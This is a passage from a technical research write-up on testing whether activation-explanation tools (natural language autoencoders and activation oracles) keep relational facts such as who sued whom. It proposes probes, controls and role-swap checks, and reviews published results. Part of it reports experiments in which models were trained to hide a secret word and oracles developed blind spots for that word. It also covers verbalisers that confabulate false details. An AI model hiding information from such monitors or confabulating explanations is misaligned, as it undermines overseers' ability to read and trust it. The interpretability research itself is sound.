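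The judge can do this coding without seeing the input. It records which of the two names appear, what connects them and who fills which role, and a program compares the answers with the true sentence. An explanation states the direction if a reader could use it to rule out the role-swapped sentence. This rule settles most of the hard cases:

- "A dispute between Ana and Ben" is flattened, because it fits "Ben sued Ana" just as well. The order of the names makes no difference.
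- "Ben was sued by Ana" keeps the relation. "Ben was sued" has one participant missing, but the tester should note that it gives Ben's role, since this is evidence that the verbaliser can read roles.
- "A lawsuit between Ana and Ben, with Ben's defence resting on the lease" keeps the relation by implication, because the defence belongs to the person being sued. "Ben's lawyer" would leave it open, because both sides have lawyers.
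- "Ana v. Ben" also keeps it by implication, for readers who know that the party bringing the case normally comes first.

Implied directions need their own mark so that the tester can report results with and without them. If 6 of the 48 stated directions were only implied, 42 would be explicit.

Some explanations contradict themselves. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* includes one for a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Similarly, if one snippet of an explanation has Ana suing Ben and another has Ben suing Ana, the reader can't tell who sued whom. The tester should count such explanations separately and treat them as giving no direction when calculating accuracy.

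"Maria is suing Tom" counts as both missing, but it also deserves a separate mark, because many such explanations would be evidence against the idea that verbalisers keep the words and lose the structure.

Automatic judges will probably code relations less accurately than names. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) describes a "keyword trap", in which models tag a relation because the right words are present. One tag required a character to notice something that prompts an action. Three models applied it to a sentence about a dog pestering someone for sausages, apparently because "dog" and "sausages" occurred together. The paper suggests automating the labels for times and places but keeping human oversight for relational ones. In a role test, a judge with this weakness would count "a court case with Ana and Ben as the parties" as "Ana sued Ben", which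 would make flattening look rarer than it is. A person should therefore check a sample of the direction codes.

### Comparing the relation with a control detail

Both participants appear in 160 of the 200 explanations, and 48 of those 160 (30%) state a direction. To find out whether 30% is low, the tester adds a city to the test sentences as a control. Half of the sets use Leeds and half use Bristol, as in "In Leeds, Ana sued Ben." For a lawsuit, this is the city of the court. Suppose a probe recovers the city as accurately as it recovers the roles, and 112 of the 160 explanations (70%) name a city.

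If the verbaliser omitted the direction only as often as it omits the city, about 112 of the 160 explanations would state the direction. Only 48 do, a shortfall of 40 percentage points. The standard error is roughly 5 points if the explanations are independent, and at most about 10 if those in each set of four sentences succeed or fail together. The shortfall is therefore well beyond chance, and a general tendency to leave out details doesn't explain it.

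The comparison uses only the 160 explanations that contain both names, because the other 40 may have failed in a different way. Across all 200 explanations, the names appear 350 of a possible 400 times (87.5%). If the verbaliser omitted each name independently, about 3 explanations would lack both, but 10 do. Some of those 10 are probably about something else.

Restricting the comparison in this way can also introduce bias, because the things an explanation mentions may compete for space. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports what looks like an example. Its researchers combined activations from the words of an analogy, so that the result should point to a missing word, and checked which words the explanations named. At one token position, 80–87% of all explanations named the missing word, compared with 91–95% of those that named neither of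 two input words. Explanations that name both Ana and Ben may likewise have less room for anything else. Both rates must therefore come from the same explanations, so that the same limit applies to the city.

A stated city may also be wrong. Suppose 98 of the 112 stated cities are right, and 40 of the 48 stated directions. The verbaliser then gives the correct city in 61% of all 160 cases and the correct direction in 25%. Some of the 40 correct directions are presumably lucky guesses, since a guess about two roles is right half the time. If the 8 reversals came from guessing, about 8 of the correct directions did too, which leaves 32, or 20%. A guessed city is much less likely to be right, because the verbaliser can name any city. Correcting for guesses therefore makes little difference to the gap.

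### Matching the control for variance

A control that the probe reads equally well can still be a poor match. As the earlier calculation showed, a probe can read a relation almost perfectly when it accounts for only 2% of an activation's variance. It could read a city that accounts for 8% just as well, but stating the city would improve an NLA's reconstruction accuracy four times as much as stating the relation. The verbaliser might then leave out the relation because it accounts for so little variance, as it would any other small detail.

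Details that aren't relations do seem to disappear in this way. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several kinds of information over 500 training steps. For roughly the first 100 steps, explanations became better at indicating when a book was written and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem. They then became worse at both, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may have helped reconstruction too little, so the verbaliser replaced it with something more useful.

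The tester can estimate the city's share of the variance the same way as the relation's, from pairs of sentences that differ only in the city. These extra sentences take little compute because they need activations but no explanations.

It is best to measure several possible controls. The test scenarios in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a story and a marketplace, are a useful example. The paper builds each by filling the slots of a fixed template, so the content is known exactly. The token at which it reads the activation determines whether a slot's content is still present, has faded or hasn't come up yet. A template such as "On Monday in Leeds, Ana sued Ben over a van" would provide a weekday, a city and an object as possible controls, each with its own probe at the full stop.

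Suppose the city accounts for 4% of the variance, and the weekday and the relation account for 2% each. If 52% of the explanations state the weekday, the fair prediction for the direction is 52% instead of 70%. The shortfall is then 22 points instead of 40, so nearly half of the apparent effect was due to the difference in variance. An auditor would still be missing the direction in 70% of these explanations, so the tester should report both comparisons. Only the comparison with the weekday, which is matched on variance, is evidence about whether verbalisers treat relations differently from other information.

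### Sampling the same activation several times

A verbaliser chooses its words partly at random, so it can write several different explanations of one activation. If it left out the direction by chance, the direction should turn up in another attempt. Suppose every activation has the same 30% chance of getting a direction in each explanation that names both people. The share of activations with at least one stated direction in five such explanations is then

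1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.83

If the verbaliser always stated the direction for 30% of the activations and never for the rest, only 30% of activations would have it stated in at least one of five explanations. If half of the activations had a 60% chance per explanation and the other half had none, the average would still be 30% per explanation, but the share with at least one statement in five would be 49%. An equal 30% chance for every activation would give 83%. A result far below 83% therefore means that the loss is systematic for some activations, and reading more explanations of those won't help.

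Before attributing the omissions to the verbaliser, the tester should check the probe's results for the activations whose explanations never state a direction. If the probe's confidence is low for these too, they may not hold the relation clearly. The tester should also run the same test on the city. If each explanation has a 70% chance of naming the city, at least one of five should name it for 99.8% of the activations. If the measured share is well below that, the verbaliser is explaining certain activations poorly, regardless of which detail is tested.

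A result near 83% does not rule out guessing. A verbaliser that assigned the roles at random in 30% of its explanations would also reach 83%, and it would state the *correct* direction at least once for 56% of the activations. Checking whether the attempts agree would reveal the guessing, because the statements about any one activation would split about evenly between the two directions. A result near 83% also does not show that the omission is ordinary. A verbaliser with the same preference for "a lawsuit involving Ana and Ben" for every activation would pass the test while still stating the direction much less often than the city. Repeated sampling shows whether the loss is concentrated in particular activations, but the control detail is still necessary to show whether the loss is specific to the relation.

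Bazzani and Mossing use repeated sampling in two ways. On 4,913 maths problems, they count a success if any of five explanations describes a plausible method. To test whether explanations reveal that a model has made something up, they generate 48 explanations for each activation and report the share that reveal it. For a role test, the share is closer to what someone reading a single explanation would see, while success in any of five shows what an auditor who reads all five might find.

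Filtering repeated samples by agreement can also remove relations from explanations. Torrielli and colleagues describe earlier work that reduced false answers from activation oracles by sampling several answers and keeping only those with enough agreement. Suppose an auditor used a similar filter to keep only the details that appear in at least three of five free explanations. At the rates in the example, and if the attempts were independent, the filter would keep the city for 84% of the activations and the direction for 16%. The difference would grow from 40 points to 68, even if every stated direction were correct.

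### Allowing more text, or asking directly

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explanations can run to almost 500 tokens, while Bazzani and Mossing limit theirs to 150. If lack of space caused the omissions, a higher limit should make explanations state both the direction and the city more often. If the rate for the city rose from 70% to 80% while the rate for the direction stayed at 30%, space would be an unlikely cause. Flattening should produce this result, since stating the direction takes hardly any extra words.

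Raising the token limit can only change explanations that reach it, so the first step is to count how many do. A verbaliser trained with a limit of 150 tokens was never rewarded for text beyond that point, so it may repeat itself when given more room. Retraining it with a higher limit would be fairer but would take a lot of compute. An easier test is to cut the existing explanations after 50, 100 and 150 tokens and record when the direction and the city first appear. If the direction usually appears near the end, the limit may well be cutting it off in other explanations.

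Longer explanations also leave more room for guesses. If raising the length limit adds ten correct directions and ten reversed ones, the stating rate rises, but a reader can't rely on the new statements.

Suppose the verbaliser answers the direct question "Who sued whom?" correctly for 90% of the activations, close to the probe's 94%. Then it can extract the roles but leaves them out of its free explanations. If it gets the city right 90% of the time but the roles only 50%, it either can't extract the roles or never learned to answer questions about them. If it fails on both, the problem may have nothing to do with relations.

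An NLA's verbaliser trains on one fixed prompt and usually needs further training before it can answer questions. That training changes the model, so a correct answer may come from a skill the original verbaliser lacked. Question training can also fail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made some oracles by training a model first to recover the text before an activation, then to answer questions. In one test, oracles trained on two or three million text-recovery examples ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

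An oracle may also reply "They are in a legal dispute", which is true but doesn't answer the question. *Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests that the widely used LatentQA training data may encourage such vagueness. The city question helps here too, because an oracle that answers it with "somewhere in England" is vague in general, not only about relations.

### True themes and false details

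NLA explanations have a known weakness that can resemble flattening. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the claims that could be checked against the text and grade each one for truth and specificity. Claims about themes, such as that a passage concerned historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims about specific details, such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one claim about a passage on Korean historical records named a particular historical source that the passage never mentioned.

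Readers who follow Anthropic's advice and trust only the themes won't learn the direction from either confabulated or flattened explanations. But a flattened explanation omits the direction, whereas a confabulated one gives a definite, wrong answer, so confabulation should produce reversed and replaced relations, along with wrong cities. In the invented example, only 8 explanations reverse the relation and 112 flatten it, so confabulation can't be the main problem. The result also explains why the control has to be a specific detail. A theme such as "legal news" would probably appear more often than the direction even if the verbaliser had no particular trouble with relations.

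*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* measured how common false details are in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the source text, excluding predictions about later text and claims about the open model's hidden reasoning. The source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the remaining claims. The explanations were evidently still very informative about the text, because a judge that read only the explanations could pick the true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

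Researchers disagree about whether training increases false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, but in the later paper's retrained NLAs for three open models, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose as reconstruction improved. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a steeper decline for Qwen2.5-7B, with plausible statements falling from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning to 7.6% at the end. It also describes a verbaliser initially trained on entirely implausible statements. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of that verbaliser's statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as the others. The studies used different models and graders, so a tester should measure the rate for the verbaliser under test instead of relying on a published figure.

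The same study's alternative reward, which uses a distribution of activations instead of a single reconstructed vector, may help. For Gemma-3-12B, it reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, while the explanations remained about as useful in the study's other tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found a partial way to recognise true claims. They generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This check doesn't work for a test sentence as short as "Ana sued Ben.", because the model hasn't read the whole relation until the last name, so almost no earlier token's explanation could state it correctly. The tester can add a neutral sentence, such as "The hearing is next week.", and check whether the explanation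 of each of its tokens says who sued whom.

Attempts to reduce confabulation can produce text that looks even more like flattening. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims but became vague. For a text about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained with the reward described an academic event, probably at a university, but named no university. They later limited the reward to a short phase at the end of training, which made the text only slightly vaguer. A vague verbaliser would write "a legal dispute between two people" for Ana and Ben, but it would also leave out the control detail, Leeds, so a reader could tell that vagueness was the cause.

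### Blind spots for single words

Activation oracles can also learn to leave out one particular word. In their hidden-word experiments, Bersia and Gaintseva used versions of Qwen3-8B, each with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They made four models for each word by varying the models' behaviour and other training data. They then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each model, and another on those of the original Qwen3-8B.

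An oracle that trained on a model hiding "leaf" might be expected to become especially good at finding "leaf". Instead it became worse. For models that gave clues without naming their word, and whose extra training consisted only of this game, the results were:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
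| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The differences were smaller for models that refused to give clues, which were harder for every oracle to read. The blind spot depended on the word, not on which model the oracle was reading. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

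The word was apparently still present inside the oracle. When the "leaf" oracle read activations from models giving hints, a probe on one of its late layers identified which of the five words was hidden with 93% accuracy, compared with 94% for the original oracle and 20% for guessing. Yet when the researchers converted the state at that layer into word probabilities, "leaf" typically ranked 8,788th in the "leaf" oracle and third in the original. Removing the oracle's extra training from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word.

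Bersia and Gaintseva note that their probes on the word-hiding models may have detected the individual model instead of the hidden word, because the same models supplied both training and test examples. The probes inside the oracles have the same weakness. The experiments also cover only one base model and five words, so it is unclear how common such blind spots are.

One such blind spot is dropout, in which the oracle loses a word rather than the connection between two words. If it lost "Ben", it would write "Ana has filed a lawsuit", which the coding scheme already separates from flattening. If it lost "sue", it might write only "Ana and Ben". That counts as flattened because it names both people without connecting them, but the cause would be a missing content word.

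The tester can tell a lost relation from trouble with a single word by using many names and several verbs, and reporting the results for each. If the explanations leave out who sued whom but do say who hired, accused or replaced whom, the verbaliser probably has trouble with the word "sued". If they leave out who did what to whom for all four verbs, but still mention the lawsuit, the job, the accusation and the replacement, trouble with one word can't explain the omission.

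## Finding the stage at which the relation is lost

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the verbaliser writes the explanation and the reconstructor turns it back into an activation vector. Either can be the reason an explanation loses a relation. If the reconstructor returns the same vector for "Ana sued Ben" and "Ben sued Ana", training does not reward the verbaliser for stating who sued whom. The text may also contain the roles in a form that the reconstructor can use but a human reader would miss. Four checks on role-swapped pairs can distinguish these cases.

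### Four checks

Let h_A be the activation at the full stop of "Ana sued Ben." and h_B the activation at the full stop of "Ben sued Ana." The verbaliser writes an explanation z of h_A, and the reconstructor turns it into the vector AR(z).

1. Probe the original activation. If a well-controlled linear probe can't recover the roles from h_A and h_B, there is no demonstrated loss to locate.
2. Read the explanation. A judge who hasn't seen the input records whether z gives the roles correctly, reverses them or leaves them open.
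3. Run the same probe on the reconstruction AR(z).
4. Exchange the roles in the explanation to get z′, and see whether AR(z′) lies closer to h_B than AR(z) does.

The third check works because the reconstructor receives only the text of the explanation. Both sentences of a pair contain the same names, so the reconstructor can't infer the roles from general knowledge. If the probe identifies the roles correctly from the reconstructions well over half the time, the explanations must have contained information about the roles.

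The tester has to train the probe on activations scaled to length 1, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation this way. Reconstructions also tend to lie closer to the average than real activations do, so a threshold fitted to the originals may put nearly all the reconstructions on one side. It is safer to check which of the two reconstructions in a pair gets the higher score for "Ana is the plaintiff". The tester should also train a fresh probe on the reconstructions, in case the reconstructor represents the roles along a slightly different direction.

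For the fourth check, the tester can measure how much of the real difference between the two activations the edit reproduces:

t = (AR(z′) − AR(z)) · (h_B − h_A) / ‖h_B − h_A‖²

A t of 1 means that swapping the roles in the text moves the reconstruction towards h_B by the full distance between the real activations, and a t of 0 means no movement in that direction. The swap also changes the order of the names, so it needs a control that changes the order but keeps the roles, such as rewriting "Ana sued Ben" as "Ben was sued by Ana". If both edits give a similar t, the reconstructor is responding to name order.

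A flattened explanation has no roles to exchange, so the tester can instead add "Ana is the plaintiff" to one copy and "Ben is the plaintiff" to another, then calculate t from the two reconstructions. This shows whether the reconstructor would have used the relation if the verbaliser had stated it.

| Roles in the original activation | Roles in the explanation | Roles in the reconstruction | Effect of exchanging or adding roles | Conclusion |
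|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not found | Any | Any | Any | No loss shown |
| Found | Correct | Correct | Moves towards h_B | Relation kept throughout |
| Found | Left open | Not found | Moves towards h_B | Lost by the verbaliser |
| Found | Reversed | Reversed | Moves back towards h_A | Reversed by the verbaliser |
| Found | Correct | Not found | No movement | Stated, but ignored by the reconstructor |
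| Found | Left open | Not found | No movement | Left out by the verbaliser, and useless to the reconstructor |
| Found | Left open | Correct | Either | Absent from the plain reading, but recoverable from the text |

In the invented example, 48 of the 200 explanations state the roles, 8 of them wrongly. If the reconstructor uses these statements, the probe should find the stated roles in all 48 reconstructions, including the 8 wrong ones. The other 152 explanations do not state the roles. If they contained no information about the roles, the probe would be right by chance for about 76 of their reconstructions, with a standard deviation of 6. If it were right for 120, the explanations would contain a cue that the judge missed, perhaps that the plaintiff is usually named first.

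### Why the verbaliser left it out

Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons why useful information is missing from an explanation. The activation may not contain it, training may not reward the verbaliser for including it, or the verbaliser may not yet have learned to include it despite the reward. They infer the reason from how scores change during training. They suspect that the activations hold little information about whether a misleading hint had influenced an answer, because scores for detecting this stopped improving after the first 100 steps and didn't respond to changes in the method. Scores for naming hidden words kept rising for most of training, which suggests that the verbaliser was still learning.

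For a relation, the tester can use the probe and the added sentence instead of relying on training curves. The probe shows whether the information is present, and the added sentence shows whether stating it would increase the reward. Suppose the reconstruction error is 0.30 for "a lawsuit involving Ana and Ben", 0.28 with the correct plaintiff added and 0.36 with the wrong one. A correct statement would then have increased the reward, so the verbaliser either can't extract the roles reliably or hasn't learned to state them. If all three errors are 0.30, stating the roles doesn't change the reward, so training doesn't encourage the verbaliser to mention them.

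When stating the relation would be useful, the tester can train probes on the verbaliser's own layers to find where the relation is lost. If probes can recover the roles from its late layers but its text omits them, the verbaliser extracted the roles and failed to put them into words. If probes can't recover them from any layer, it probably never extracted them from the activation.

### One false claim in an otherwise unchanged text

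No published study covered here runs all four checks on role-swapped pairs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* combines the first with a version of the fourth. It fits a new linear probe to determine what an activation holds, and counts a claim as grounded to the extent that flipping the claim makes the reconstruction worse.

Denamganaï tests edited claims in more detail, in a draft on one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The activations come from layer 21, two tokens before the end of real conversations with chatbots. To score a possible account c of an activation h, the draft passes the account to the reconstructor and measures the cosine of the angle between the result and the activation:

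score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

This should favour the NLA, because a human reader has neither the original activation nor the reconstructor's experience of the verbaliser's style. The "true" account is the verbaliser's own explanation. For each of 40 conversations, the easy test compared the true account with eight explanations of other conversations. The true account won all 320 comparisons.

The harder test used rivals that differed in a single claim. Another model rewrote each explanation and kept 96–98% of its wording. In one case it changed only "trademark" to "copyright", which made one of nine claims false. Many of the rewrites only substituted a synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits", and a judge confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the one-claim rivals. Against those rivals, the true account had the 60.2% success rate mentioned earlier. This average over 35 conversations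 has a standard error of 6.7 points and a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so it is consistent with guessing. Rivals with two or four false claims gave similar results, and the three averages ranged from 56% to 64%.

The rivals still identified the activation almost as well as the original explanation did. Denamganaï picked the right activation out of 40 candidates 94.9% of the time with a rival, and 95.0% of the time with the original.

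The geometry helps to explain this. The reconstruction from an unedited explanation already misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token turns the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for small angles, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

This is an increase of 0.06 degrees, the same as Denamganaï measured for the false rivals. Using an explanation of a different conversation adds almost 24 degrees.

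A score for the whole vector is therefore an insensitive test of whether a claim has affected the reconstructor's output. The reconstruction can move noticeably in one direction while its total error barely changes, so the third and fourth checks measure movement along the direction of the roles. Denamganaï's draft hints that a finer measure would detect more. A trained probe on the reconstructor's output distinguished original explanations from cosmetically altered ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the cosine. The draft does not yet include a test of that probe on the false rivals.

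The rivals change claims in general, and Denamganaï doesn't report results for role swaps separately. Replacing "trademark" with "copyright" introduces a new content word, whereas a role swap only rearranges the existing words. A reconstructor that relies mainly on which words are present would therefore do worse on role swaps than on these rivals.

### Predictions that failed

Before the experiments, Denamganaï predicted that fluent false rivals would be harder to reject than crude word replacements, because errors are harder to spot in fluent text. Instead, the true account beat the rivals 10 to 15 percentage points more often than it beat texts with the same number of mechanically replaced words. Only one of the three differences was significant at the 5% level, and only just (p = 0.048). But six ways of replacing a single word all gave results between 48% and 51%, so the 60.2% for false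 claims may reflect a weak response to truth.

Another prediction was that the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private dialect in training. The reconstructor would then work poorly on text by any other author, and the rivals might have lost because of their wording. To test this, Denamganaï had the outside model paraphrase 60 explanations and measured the damage as a fraction of the angle between the reconstruction and one from another conversation's explanation. The median damage was only 0.021, so this prediction failed too.

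Shuffling all the words of an explanation did more damage (0.152), so the reconstructor does use word order, although most of what distinguishes one conversation from another survives the shuffle. Denamganaï warns against treating these ratios as shares of the information, since angles don't convert to information in any simple way.

The paraphrase result is encouraging for the fourth check, which depends on text the tester has edited. However, about 5% of the paraphrases caused damage above 0.25, and Denamganaï couldn't tell which ones by reading them. A single edited explanation may therefore be misleading, so the tester should average over many.

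### The assumption that the explanation is true

All of these comparisons assume that the verbaliser's explanation is true of the activation. Denamganaï openly makes this assumption because nobody can look up what an activation means. A rival counts as false if its new content doesn't occur in the conversation. But NLAs often confabulate, so the original content may not occur there either. If the explanation wrongly mentions trademarks in a conversation about patents, changing "trademark" to "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, so the comparison has no correct answer.

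This could hide a much better reconstructor. Suppose only a quarter of the altered claims were true to begin with. A reconstructor that preferred the true version 90% of the time in those cases, and guessed in the others, would score

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60

A quarter is plausible, because *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* found that the source text supported only 7–24% of the checked claims from four released NLAs. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor responds to true claims.

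Role-swapped pairs don't require the assumption. The input states who sued whom, the probe confirms that the activation encodes this relation, and the tester can write both the true and the false statement. Each pair also provides a real activation, h_B, that the false statement should describe.

### Do small changes in wording force near-chance results?

Denamganaï proposes a bound under which training would be expected to produce the weak result. The bound assumes that a reconstructor responds smoothly to text. If an edit changes a fraction w of the wording, the reconstruction rotates by an angle of at most Lw, where L is a constant for that reconstructor. Converting angles to cosines introduces another constant, C, so the true account's average lead over a rival is at most CLw.

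The lead also varies from one conversation to the next. The draft treats this variation as normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The probability that the true account wins then satisfies

P(true account wins) ≤ 1/2 + CLw / (σ√(2π))

For example, if the largest possible average lead is a quarter of the noise, the true account can win at most 60% of the time. Swapping two names in a 100-word explanation changes only 2% of the words, so the bound seems to apply to role swaps too. Denamganaï presents the bound as a conjecture and notes that both of its assumptions can be measured.

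There is a difficulty with the argument, however. If no 2% edit can turn the reconstruction by more than L × 0.02, this limits the lead in every single conversation as well as on average. The lead always lies between −CLw and +CLw, so its standard deviation σ can't be larger than CLw. The fraction CLw/σ is then at least 1, and the bound never falls below

1/2 + 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.90

Smoothness alone therefore can't force the result close to 50%. The result will be close to 50% only if the average lead is small compared with its variation between conversations. Denamganaï's 60.2% corresponds to an average lead of about 0.26 standard deviations. The ratio could be very different for role swaps, so the tester has to measure it for them.

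### Edits that change the model's behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' editing experiments suggest that the reconstructor can pass on more than a topic. They edit an explanation, reconstruct both versions and take the difference v between the two vectors. Then they add it to the model's activation h while the model is running:

h → h + α‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

In one experiment, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and then a user's request for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number, but it always gave an odd one when the line of code was removed. The researchers took explanations of the activation at the end of the line and changed statements such as "even is rewarded" to "even is penalized". Adding the resulting vector, at a strength set by the number α, made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, and every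 answer was still a number.

The edit concerns a link between even numbers and reward, so the result is some evidence that relational content passes through the reconstructor. But the vector might carry only the idea of a penalty in place of a reward, while the model gets the link to even numbers from the code in its prompt. To rule this out, the researchers could start from "even numbers are rewarded and odd numbers are penalized" and swap "even" and "odd". Both versions would contain the same words, so the difference vector could not simply add the idea of a penalty.

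Šekrst and Geld object that the experiment doesn't reveal a belief. They suggest that the vector may just carry the content of the edit, and that the model may respond as it would to a prompt with the same content. This objection matters for claims about what Opus believes, but much less for finding where a relation is lost, because if the vector carries the edited relation, the reconstructor has preserved it.

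The result is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus gave even answers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model. Their edit of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time. When they replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding a difference, Opus didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A role edit may therefore fail to change the model's answers because of the layer, not the reconstructor.

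A tester could apply this recipe to the lawsuit by swapping Ana and Ben in the explanation, adding the difference vector at the full stop and asking the model who sued. If the answer switched from Ana to Ben, that would be stronger evidence than a change in t alone, because it would show that the model can use the relation the reconstructor produced.

### Which parts of the text the reconstructor relies on

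A relation may have little effect on the reconstruction because of where it appears in the text. Explanations from the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B usually have three paragraphs. One describes the kind of document, one quotes and explains the context, and the last describes the current token. In an informal experiment posted on a forum, removing the last paragraph increased the reconstruction error far more than removing the other two together.

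This may be why an NLA can reconstruct well from mostly false text. Denamganaï reports that an NLA warm-started on implausible statements reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68, although 99.3% of its statements stayed implausible. An ordinary NLA reached 0.70. But the warm-start texts with implausible statements almost always quoted the last word correctly, and an NLA trained on final paragraphs alone reached 0.67.

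In a test at the full stop, the last paragraph would be about a punctuation mark, and a statement about who sued whom would more naturally go in an earlier one. If the reconstructor makes little use of the earlier paragraphs, the relation may have no effect even when the verbaliser states it clearly. To find out, the tester can move the same sentence to the last paragraph and repeat the fourth check. Punctuation was also harder to reconstruct than whole words in the Gemma data, so the tester should report the FVE at the full stop separately.

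Names seem to affect the FVE more than themes do. The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* describes an experiment with 400 explanations of activations from Qwen3.6-27B. Replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, whereas rewriting topics and style lowered it by 0.072. With Anthropic's public checkpoints, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103. In one explanation, where "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond" became "Austin", the FVE fell by 0.89.

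The input didn't support about 90% of the specific details, so the reconstructor was relying heavily on wrong names. To fix this, the post adds a reward for names and numbers that occur in the source text. Over 800 training steps, the share of names and numbers that occur there rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. But "Ben sued Ana" would get the full reward for a text in which Ana sued Ben, because both names occur in it. The entity replacements don't test roles either. They show that the reconstructor responds to who is mentioned, which flattened explanations already preserve.

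Deleting claims is another way to test what the reconstructor uses. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this, true claims mattered more than false ones on average, but the results for individual texts were so noisy that they call the reconstructor a weak verifier of single claims. To test a relation, we can compare "Ana is suing Ben" with "a lawsuit involving Ana and Ben", which keeps the participants but deletes their roles. The probe's score on the two reconstructions is probably more sensitive to this deletion than the total error is, for the geometric reason given above.

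In their tests of whole explanations, compressing the text to two or three sentences or rewriting it to be coherent lowered the FVE substantially, while paraphrasing, translating or reordering the bullet points did not. The coherence rewrite removed contradictory claims, so those claims had apparently been helping the reconstruction. Likewise, an explanation in which Ana sues Ben in one snippet and Ben sues Ana in another might be more useful to the reconstructor than to a reader. The tester should therefore swap the roles in each snippet separately as well as in the whole text.

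### Shuffling in blocks of n words

Denamganaï's full shuffle shows that word order makes some difference to the reconstructor, but not how much order it needs. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, developed a graded version for a different kind of text, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers a question. They cut the text into blocks of n words and shuffled the blocks, keeping the word order within each one. With n = 1, this is an ordinary word shuffle, and larger blocks keep longer phrases intact.

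They then gave the shuffled reasoning to a model and measured how often it chose the right answer. For one combination of models on a multiple-choice benchmark, the results were:

| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3% |
| Whole sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Original order | 84.2% |

To summarise how much order a block size restores, Wang and Wei use a gap-recovery score:

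GR(n) = (accuracy at n − accuracy with words shuffled) / (accuracy with sentences shuffled − accuracy with words shuffled)

For blocks of three words, the score is 8.7 / 13.9 = 0.63. The critical window is the smallest block size n that scores at least 0.5. It was often three words when the reasoning texts were shuffled, but much larger when the questions were shuffled. We therefore can't infer from these results what a reconstructor needs.

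To adapt the method to NLAs, the tester shuffles the explanations, passes them to the reconstructor and replaces accuracy in the formula with a measure of the reconstruction. It is worth calculating the score twice, once with the FVE and once with the role probe's accuracy. The FVE may recover with very short blocks, because it depends largely on which words are present. The roles need the phrase that expresses them to stay in one piece. If the block boundaries start at a random word, a phrase of k words remains inside one block with probability

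(n − k + 1) / n

for n of at least k. "Ana sued Ben" has three words, so it survives in 33% of cases with blocks of three and 80% with blocks of ten. "Ben was sued by Ana" has five words and survives in 60% of cases with blocks of ten. If the reconstructor reads roles from such phrases, the probe's accuracy should rise with n at roughly these rates. If accuracy stays near 50% at every block size and in the original order, either the explanations don't contain the roles or the reconstructor doesn't use them. To separate the two, the tester should use explanations that state the roles explicitly.

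The probe should score close to 50% when all the words are shuffled. A higher score would mean that something other than word order reveals the roles. For example, the verbaliser might mention the plaintiff twice and the defendant once.

A shuffle can also leave more order in place than intended. In *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues found that language models trained on shuffled sentences still retained information about word order, partly because of how earlier researchers had implemented the shuffling. With NLA explanations, the score may also depend on how the shuffle treats words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces. Shuffling whole words keeps the pieces of a long name together and in order, whereas shuffling tokens breaks the name apart and may lower the score for that reason alone. Using names that are a single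 token avoids the problem.

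## What published tests of relations have found

No published experiment seems to have run role-swapped pairs through a verbaliser that writes free text. In the closest experiment, Dawlah and colleagues used such pairs to test a readout made of single words. Other researchers have tested free-text explanations on other kinds of relation, such as whether an influence caused an answer or how the steps of a calculation are connected.

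### The word list and the workspace

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the readout that Dawlah and colleagues tested, the Jacobian lens. They calculated its matrix J for each layer from a thousand prompts, averaging the effect of a small change in an activation h at the same token and at every later one:

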